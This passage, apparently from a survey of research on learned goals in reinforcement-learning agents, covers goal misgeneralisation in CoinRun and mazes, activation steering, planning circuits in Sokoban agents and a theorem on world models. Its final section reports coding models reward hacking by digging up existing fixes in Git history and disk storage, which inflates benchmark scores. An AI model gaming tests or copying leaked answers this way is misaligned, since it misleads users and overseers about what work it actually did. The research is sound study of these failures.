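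The team admitted several flaws in this experiment. The judges weren't told how many levels a network had trained on, but could sometimes guess from how smooth its value estimates were. They stopped judging when the trend seemed clear, which could bias the result. The judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5 percent of the features readable and the other found 8.75 percent. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven". Readability and performance on new levels rose together, so the experiment can't show whether one causes the other.

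Adding levels did not vary everything. However many levels the agent trained on, the coin was always at the end.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on a slightly different version of CoinRun, in which the coin was always against a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain the term.

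The success rate alone makes the agent look better than it is, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues calculated a different baseline, based on how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

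To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, but its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The agent had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in its actions and being at the wall in its value estimate. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The 2026 safety report describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, which fits the value estimate better than the agent's movements.

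### Why the coin detector was misleading

The researchers who moved the coin also tested Hilton's published network, which has the coin detector. It failed to pursue coins too, running past the coin unless it happened to bump into it. So a difference between the two teams' agents doesn't explain their findings.

Part of the answer is that Hilton's main analysis concerned the value estimate, which a PPO agent doesn't use to choose actions. The permeable wall shows that the value estimate and the agent's actions can diverge. Even if a coin raises the value estimate, it may not change what the agent does, because at the end of an ordinary level moving right is the best action whether or not the network detects the coin.

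The other part is that the team labelled the detector from ordinary levels, where coins and end walls appear together. A channel that responds to any coin would have almost the same top examples as one that responds only to a coin near an end wall. Hilton's team had noticed a related problem. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same in every training level, but a coin on its own would add 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

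The team that moved the coin applied Hilton's tools to the new levels. They found that the coin mostly stopped contributing to the value estimate, and that several features mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, with no one clear coin detector. They thought the network's response to coins depended on context, but described these results as somewhat inconclusive.

Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, and raised four points about the follow-up:

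- His network had trained on the original game, while the moved-coin levels came from a newer version without the speed squares, so they were more unfamiliar than the researchers had realised.
- They had chosen which features to display using the moved-coin levels. The old coin detector might still have had an effect too weak for the method to select it.
- A smaller contribution from the coin could mean that the detector responded less, or that later layers made less use of it. He thought it was probably a mixture of both.
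- The example patches show only the strongest responses. One feature in his own study had a buzzsaw in every example but often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

These are good reasons not to conclude that the detector had disappeared. But it would still have been wrong to predict from the original videos that an agent with a coin detector would go to the coin.

A later experiment suggests that information about the coin may not reach the end of the network. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask an expert agent for its next move when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, so its uncertainty gave little warning that it was heading for the wrong place. Asking at random moments worked better.

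They then trained a separate controller on the moved-coin levels to decide when the agent should ask. A controller given the screen triggered a request 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer triggered one 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. This seems too strong, because the coin may be detectable in earlier layers, as in Hilton's network, and ledges may have been a good enough cue for the controller. Training a probe to predict the coin's position from each layer would test this more directly.

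### A maze agent with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner helped, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

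Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these networks, with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision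 square mattered even after the model accounted for the number of steps, although the agent can't walk through walls. The agent apparently responded to how close the cheese looked, as well as how long it would take to reach.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. Training can't have produced only the goal "go to the corner", because the cheese could be on any open square in the block and an agent that only went to the corner would often have missed it. The statistics would also fit an agent with one rule that weighs how near the cheese is against a general pull towards the top right. Either description predicts behaviour better than a single destination does.

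### Redirecting the agent by editing activations

A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. The researchers looked at these activations in mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's location.

They tested this by replacing the activations of those 11 channels with activations recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should not affect the agent's choice when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 percent when it was in a different place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else that affects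 the agent's choice.

The researchers then set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to +5.5 at a place they chose. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The agent was easier to redirect to places near its usual route to the top right than to distant ones.

To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to a target square, a kind of average probability per step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, the mean was 0.647 across all targets when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the agent follows the whole path only about 1.3 percent of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6 percent. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so, as with the buzzsaws, the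 network must have had other ways of detecting the object.

Another edit used a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze while the agent was at its starting square. Subtracting this vector throughout the maze made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together made the agent avoid the cheese and go to the corner.

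It is debatable whether such edits change what the agent pursues. One reader of the project objected that channel 55 may only encode where the cheese is, in which case editing it gives the agent a false location without changing its goal. Alexander Turner, who supervised the work, replied that by "motivation" he meant any part of the computation that draws the agent towards a place, including the part that locates the cheese.

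The distinction between what an agent detects and what it pursues matters to anyone who wants to remove a bad goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the screen, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. An agent edited this way would presumably still go for cheese in a different place.

Researchers are still developing this kind of control. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) takes a stated preference for behaviour, such as taking one of two routes to a goal, and uses one gradient update to fit changes to the activations of two hidden layers, leaving the weights fixed. Before this update, the policy had learned only to reach the goal, with no preference between the routes.

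### Training on the levels that tell goals apart

The simplest way to prevent the CoinRun failure is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level, and those agents could then find coins anywhere in a level. Both fixes are easy to make, but the designer first has to suspect that the agent is confusing the coin with the end of the level.

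*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require this suspicion. The method uses regret, the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. Suppose the maximum return is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret in those rare levels can be close to 1. If a second program, called the adversary, keeps selecting levels with high regret, the agent will train on them until it learns to go to the cheese.

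They prove that if levels like these make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training, a policy can pursue the wrong goal and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

In experiments where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained in the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal until about 10 percent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods prevented this at 1 percent, and some at even lower percentages. In another task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training was reliable at 1 percent. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every task and training method.

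The theorem assumes an ideal adversary, but most of the adversaries in the experiments could only select or slightly alter levels they had already met, so they couldn't help if the cheese was always in the corner. An adversary that could move the cheese prevented the failure even in that case. In a version of the keys and chests task, one adversary's estimate of the best possible return was far too low in the important levels, and its agent did worse than one trained in the ordinary way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in unusual levels. Their method would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling, because the boat had low regret under the score it was given.

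### Detecting the wrong goal before a test

A readable policy can reveal the problem before the environment changes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree to cross a small grid with lava in a fixed place and the goal always in the top right corner. By reading the tree, the researchers could tell that it had learned to solve this particular grid and not the general task. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected. This isn't quite goal misgeneralisation as Langosco and colleagues define it, because the agent lost its skill. But the researchers predicted the failure from the policy itself, which nobody had done with the coin.

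Watching an agent more closely has limits even in principle. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment, assuming that it acts on an internal model of the world.

Another approach is to predict an agent's preferences from how it was trained. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents with PPO to reach objects of particular colours and shapes. Some agents had the same goal throughout training, and others switched from one goal to another. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours and shapes it had never seen.

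For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, the researchers gave each object a score and predicted choices from the difference between two scores. A difference of 1, for example, means the agent is expected to choose the higher-scoring object about 73 percent of the time. In 89.73 percent of pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. These agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although they never had to choose between them in training. A preference learned in the first stage also tended to persist through the second, even when the second goal had a different colour and shape.

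Brown and Young predict an agent's preferences without testing it by simulating training in a much smaller model. This model has ten parameters, one for each colour and shape, while the real network has 4.8 million. The simulation adjusts the ten parameters in the direction that would earn more reward on each goal in turn. When fitted to agents trained on one goal, the method also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

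This is the most direct attempt here to predict what an agent will pursue before running it, but calibrating the method requires trained agents that are similar enough. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once. A version of their method that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the method may not yet capture how one goal affects the next. In their mazes, agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line relied more on colour and went for the yellow gem.

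## Planning and world models inside model-free agents

The networks trained on mazes and CoinRun detected objects that mattered to the task, but an agent can detect cheese without planning a route to it. Planning means choosing an action by considering where it and later actions would lead. An agent normally needs a world model for this. MuZero, for example, learns a model for this purpose and plans by searching through it.

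A model-free agent that learned to plan anyway might be easier to inspect, because someone who could find the plan in its activations could read what the agent was about to do.

### A puzzle that punishes hasty moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid with walls and must push four boxes onto four targets. It pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull boxes or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck and one wrong push can make the level impossible. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 at every step.

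The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has three layers, each a grid the same size as the board with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates each square using the neighbouring squares, and it makes three passes through all the layers before each move. It has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3 percent of levels that were not in its training data.

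Researchers already suspected that DRC agents plan, because the agents solve more levels when they have to stand still for a few steps at the start, which would give a planner more time to compute. But a complicated set of heuristics that needs several passes to choose a move could produce the same improvement, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals.

Under one definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This definition doesn't require a separate world model, so a model-free agent can satisfy it.

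### Reading routes with probes

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would track, for each square of the board, the direction in which it will move when it next steps onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish thousands of levels and then labelled every square at every step.

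They then trained probes to predict these labels from the agent's memory. Let $g$ be the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square. For each possible answer $k$, the probe learns a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, and computes the score

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The list $w_k$ is also called a concept vector, because it is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to answer $k$. With five answers, the probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a route by itself.

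To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the board. They also tried probes that received a three-by-three block of squares. The table gives F1 scores for the second layer, which penalise both wrong predictions and missed cases. A perfect score is 1. Each score is averaged over the five answers, because a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about most squares.

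| Concept | Squares the probe receives | Agent's memory | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will step | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Where the agent will step | 9 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Where boxes will go | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Where boxes will go | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is weak because an empty square gives no information about which way a box will cross it. In the fairer nine-square comparison, probes on the agent's memory still perform much better than the baseline. Widening the view from one square to nine helps the baseline far more than it helps the probes, which suggests that the network stores its prediction about a square at that square.

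The researchers also found little evidence that the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of moves, such as left, left, up. They gave much larger probes a whole layer at once and trained them to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. So the agent seems to mark its plan on a map instead. This negative result also makes the method more credible, since it shows that probing doesn't support every hypothesis researchers test.

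### Plans that improve before the first move

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues observed the agent extending these routes from pass to pass, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time.

In one level, the agent first planned to push a box along a short route down a corridor. This would have cut the agent off from another box, and within a few passes it switched to a longer route. In another level, it first routed two boxes to the same target, then rerouted one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way round. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes used the shortcut and sometimes kept its old plan.

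The researchers treat these changes of route as evidence for their second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans. This is the weakest part of their case, because the examples come from levels built to make the plans easy to see, and a route can disappear when it runs into an obstacle, even if the agent never compares complete plans.

The evidence that plans improve with time is more systematic. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra passes. Over those passes, the routes decoded by the probes predicted what the agent later did with steadily increasing accuracy.

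They also built levels in which a hasty move makes the level unsolvable. A box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto the target immediately earns a point but seals off another box and target at the far end. With a corridor two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. To reach that rate, it needed to stand still for two steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. A search that works back from the far end would be expected to need more time for a longer corridor, while a collection of habits would have no obvious reason to.

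### Changing a plan by adding a vector

Probes alone can't test the third condition, so the researchers intervened by adding a concept vector to the activations at one square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

If $w_k$ is the vector for "never", this should make the network treat square $(x,y)$ as one it won't use.

They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short one. The researchers added the "never" vector to the short route at every step, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route until the agent had used that square. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level using the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded, averaged over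 five sets of vectors.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, concept vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, concept vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The concept vectors beat the random ones in every case, although the gap for box routes in the first layer is modest. Results for the random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Some random vectors may disrupt the short route enough that the agent avoids it, which leaves only one route. Omitting the "never" vectors made the edits less successful, particularly for the agent's own path. So some of the high scores in the first row probably come from making the agent avoid a route, which is a cruder effect than giving it a new plan.

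A further test avoids this problem. The researchers collected 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. When they added one or two concept vectors, such as the one for stepping into the corridor, the agent solved levels it had always failed. Blocking a route at random would probably not do that. In the second layer, however, editing only the box's direction did no better than a random edit.

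These edits changed the route while the boxes and targets stayed where they were, which is good evidence that the marked routes affect what the agent does. The edits to the maze network, by contrast, acted like moving or hiding the cheese.

### What the probes could have missed

The two concepts were the researchers' guesses. Both turned out to be good, but a probe can only detect what it was trained to detect, so these experiments would not have revealed anything else the agent may have tracked.

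Sokoban is also unusually convenient to study. A push affects only neighbouring squares, and the network's memory has one position for each square, so Bush and colleagues knew where in the memory to look for information about each square. They acknowledge that many other agents won't store concepts this way, including networks that control simulated robots and have no spatial layout.

Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in other networks. One had nine layers and made a single pass per move. Another had no memory, only a stack of 24 blocks of layers. In the second network, probes for box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first computed where the boxes should go and then how the agent could reach them. The researchers also report preliminary results for a version of Pac-Man. All these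 networks keep a grid that matches the board, though, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### The circuits that extend a route

Probes show that a route is present but not how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI studied this in another DRC agent trained on Sokoban. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they reported a plan in the agent's activations that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent often paced in circles at the start of a level. Pacing gives the network extra passes before the agent pushes a box, and the researchers showed that training encourages this behavior.

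Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers by hand. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, high activation at a square meant that a box or the agent would move from there in a particular direction. They could therefore read the route from these channels without a probe.

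The network builds a route in four steps:

1. It activates path channels beside the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. It extends these short segments. Suppose the channel for "box moves right" is active at a square. The weights then add activation in the same channel one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Other weights extend a route backwards from a target or turn a corner.
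3. At a wall, it adds negative activation. This spreads back along the route and erases it, so another route can take over.
4. Where two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The weights in the second step encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a transition model. The negative activation at walls adds the rule that some moves are impossible.

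Several interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the weights that let "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they forced the activation at a wall to be positive, the agent planned a route through it. Strengthening the extension weights by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Erasing the path channels' state carried over from the previous step cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the rate by 41.3 percent.

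Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes mix the path channels with others that only correlate with the plan. To test this, they tried to change the agent's next move by editing either the path channels or the directions that probes had found. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the probes' directions. The gap was smaller for box movements, at 86.3 and 82.5 percent.

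The circuits also reveal a small difference between the reward and what the network computes. Training penalized the agent 0.1 per step, so it should prefer short routes, but the activations that represent a path don't reflect its length. The agent usually takes a short route because the route's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless in ordinary levels, but people normally discover such differences only when an agent misbehaves, as with the moved coin.

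They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Whether that label fits depends on how much reasoning the definition requires. The network follows local rules for growing and erasing routes, and the account does not show it comparing the estimated total rewards of complete plans. The account is also incomplete, since the researchers could not label 21 of the channels. Most of the detailed analysis concerns one network, although they found similar parts in four others.

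### The theorem about general agents

The Sokoban agent learned part of a world model, for one puzzle. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask whether an agent that can handle many different goals must learn one. They prove that it must, under the following assumptions:

- **The environment** has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state.
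- **A goal** is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching one state eventually and another at the very next step. It can also be a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- **The agent** receives a goal as part of its input and chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best that any policy could achieve. The number $\delta$ is its failure rate.

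Pick any state, action and next state, and let $p$ be the probability that the action leads from the one state to the other. The theorem states that for any $n$ greater than 1, the agent's policy fully determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, as $O(\delta/\sqrt{n}) + O(1/n)$.

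For a transition with probability 0.7 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is within 0.15 of the true probability if the agent can handle goals of depth 21, and within 0.05 if it can handle goals of depth 201. For any failure rate below 1, the error approaches zero as the depth of the goals the agent can handle increases. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was trained or what kind of network it uses.

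### Recovering a probability from choices between goals

The proof describes a procedure that asks the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot picks up a part with probability 0.7 and can go back and try again as often as it likes. Its goal is to do one of two things:

- press the left button, then make ten attempts and succeed at most $k$ times
- press the right button, then make ten attempts and succeed more than $k$ times

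The robot can't satisfy both, so the first button it presses reveals which it considers more likely. The experimenter doesn't have to let it make the attempts. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives the following probabilities.

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | A good agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
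| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 7 or fewer |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 8 or fewer |

The agent switches at $k^* = 7$. A perfect agent would switch there only if the probability of success were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so its choices give away roughly what the probability is. With $m$ attempts, the procedure's estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k^* - \tfrac{1}{2}}{m}$$

which is 0.65 here. With 100 attempts, a perfect agent would switch at 70, and the estimate would be 0.695. A goal with $m$ attempts has depth $2m+1$: one sub-goal for the button, and two for each attempt (returning to the starting position to try, and getting the right result). Ten attempts therefore need an agent that can handle depth 21.

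An imperfect agent's switch point may be slightly wrong. With a failure rate of 0.1, the agent would still have to make the choices in the table, because any wrong choice would remove more than a tenth of its chance of success. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates between 0.55 and 0.75.

The procedure misses rare events more easily. If the robot has a 1 percent chance of dropping the part on someone's foot, the probability of "no accidents in ten attempts" is about 0.90. A good agent would always choose that goal over "at least one accident", so the procedure would estimate the risk as zero. The choice would first reverse at 69 attempts, which is a goal of depth 139. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a limited depth need not have learned low-probability transitions at all. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model for safety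 checks.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. This is compatible with the result of Yau and colleagues that an agent's route can't be determined from values alone, because their result concerns one set of values for one reward, whereas this procedure queries the same policy with many different goals.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates, but it still worked well on average.

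The agents in this experiment were model-based, though. Each learned an explicit world model and planned with it, and the procedure recovered the probabilities without access to that model. The experiment therefore tests the extraction well, but it provides no evidence about what model-free training produces.

### Why looking one step ahead is different

The theorem excludes goals of depth 1, and a second theorem explains why some agents don't need a world model. Suppose an agent only has to choose the action most likely to produce a desired result immediately. If one button turns on a lamp with probability 0.7 and another with 0.6, the agent presses the first. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01, so it only has to know which button is more likely to work.

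The proof also shows that if all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, so any policy is optimal for goals of this kind. The probability of a given transition could then be anything from 0 to 1, and no procedure could narrow it down from the agent's choices.

To choose between "more than 6 successes" and "6 or fewer" in ten attempts, the agent's policy has to reflect how likely success is, as well as which button makes it more likely.

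### How much the theorem settles

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They are replying to a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made famous in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. Their conclusion is about what an agent ends up containing, so it doesn't rule out model-free training. To produce a general agent, such training would have to teach the agent a world model along the way, as it partly did in Sokoban.

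One could object that the theorem assumes most of what it proves, because asking an agent whether more than 6 successes are more likely than 6 or fewer is almost the same as asking it for a probability. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof requires competence at only a small set of goals, and that other sets would probably work too. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), shows that even less general agents contain enough information to recover a world model. But it also notes that the central goals in the original proof test whether an agent can tell which event is more likely when it moves at random, without requiring it to move intelligently.

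The objection seems fair as a limit on what the theorem covers. The theorem would give no guarantee about an agent that was excellent at fetching cups and opening doors but hopeless at goals that involve counting successes. Most of the agents in earlier sections are even further from meeting the theorem's conditions, because they learned from a single reward and can't receive a new goal.

Sokoban violates a different assumption of the theorem, that every state can be reached from every other. Once a box is stuck in a corner, most other arrangements are out of reach. The assumption also fails in any environment where permanent damage is possible. The evidence that the Sokoban agent has a partial model comes entirely from its activations, not from the theorem.

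The follow-up relaxes two of the other assumptions, extending the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments the agent can't fully observe. The result fails in some cases, such as when every state looks the same to the agent. The best policy may then not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the agent's choices.

Richens and colleagues note that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, although no part of the table predicts anything. The Sokoban experiments support a stronger claim about one agent, because editing its plan changed what it did.

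Unlike a probe, the procedure requires only the agent's choices, so an inspector could apply it to a system whose weights are secret, without guessing which concepts the network uses. The same procedure should recover a world model from any agent that meets the assumptions, whereas a probe may need retraining whenever the network changes. However, probes may find knowledge in an agent that plans too badly to show it in its choices.

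An inspector might care more about what the agent believes than about how the environment really works. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure can also recover these beliefs, assuming the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The inspector could then use any differences between that model and the real environment to predict the agent's mistakes.

Neither version reveals which goal the agent will pursue, because the experimenter supplies the goal and the theorem assumes the agent pursues it competently. For example, an accurate model of CoinRun's dynamics would not have exposed the agent's mistake about the coin.

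Scale is the main practical obstacle. The procedure examines one transition at a time, and the test environment had 20 states. A single Sokoban board with no walls has about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and an agent. Small errors in the extracted model may also add up. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) bounds the difference between an agent's chance of success under an approximate model and its real chance, and this bound grows in proportion to the depth of the goal. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

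## Coding models that pass tests without solving the task

Finding the Sokoban agent's plan in its activations took probes or a channel-by-channel search. A language model trained to write software usually writes some reasoning in English before it acts, which ought to make it much easier to inspect.

A coding model is still a model-free policy. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop in which it works. A program called a harness gives the model a task and some tools. The model writes its reasoning and a command, and the harness runs the command and appends the output to the text so far. This repeats until the model replies without a command. The observation is the text so far, the action is whatever the model writes next, and the reward is the result of tests run on the finished code.

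Training works much as in PPO. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses a common variant in which the model attempts each problem eight times and the group's average reward replaces the value function as the baseline. If two of the eight attempts pass and earn 1, each has an advantage of 0.75, and the other six have −0.25. Training makes everything the model wrote in the two passing attempts more probable, including the reasoning. Training never fits a model of how the computer responds to commands. The language model was already trained on a great deal of text about computers, so its weights may well contain such knowledge, but not in a form an inspector can read.

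Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that tests also reward only the final answer, not the steps that led to it. A fabricated solution can therefore earn the same score as a sound one.

### Finding the fix instead of writing it

Many programming tasks come from real repairs to open-source software. The task's designer takes a version of a project from just before its developers fixed a bug, gives the model the bug report, and uses tests that fail without the fix and pass with it. Most projects store their history in a system called Git, and a carelessly made copy of the project also includes later versions that contain the fix.

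Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Maco-RL* that, during training, their models found finished code in the project's history, in build files and in installed copies of the same software. In one early run, the model copied such code in 12.33 percent of its attempts to add features to a program, but in 42.84 percent of the rewarded attempts. Further training would probably have encouraged copying, because it was more common among rewarded attempts.

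The same leak inflates the scores of finished models. *SWE-Bench-Pro*, a benchmark of such tasks, included later history. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45 to 50.58 percent and GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) removed the later history and gave three models internet access and 300 tasks. The same three models then read the logs and voted on whether each run included an attempt to obtain an existing solution. Most runs did. The highest-scoring model solved the task in 89.6 percent of its runs, and in 72.1 percent it did so with the help of a shortcut. When told to work independently, it still solved 76.9 percent, so it could apparently have solved most of these tasks without a shortcut.

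Gui's experiment tested whether models search for an answer even when there is none to find. Eight models attempted 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM, three times each, with no network access or later project history. Nearly all of them searched for the answer, first in the project's history and then in Git's internal storage or elsewhere on the disk. More models tended to search on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, only looked up installed packages in a task about building software, where doing so is ordinary.

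Gui concludes that the other models learned to search during training, in environments that leaked answers. The copying rates from Maco-RL show how this could happen, but Gui observed only finished models. Some of the searches counted, such as listing installed libraries, may also have been innocent.

### Code written for the tests

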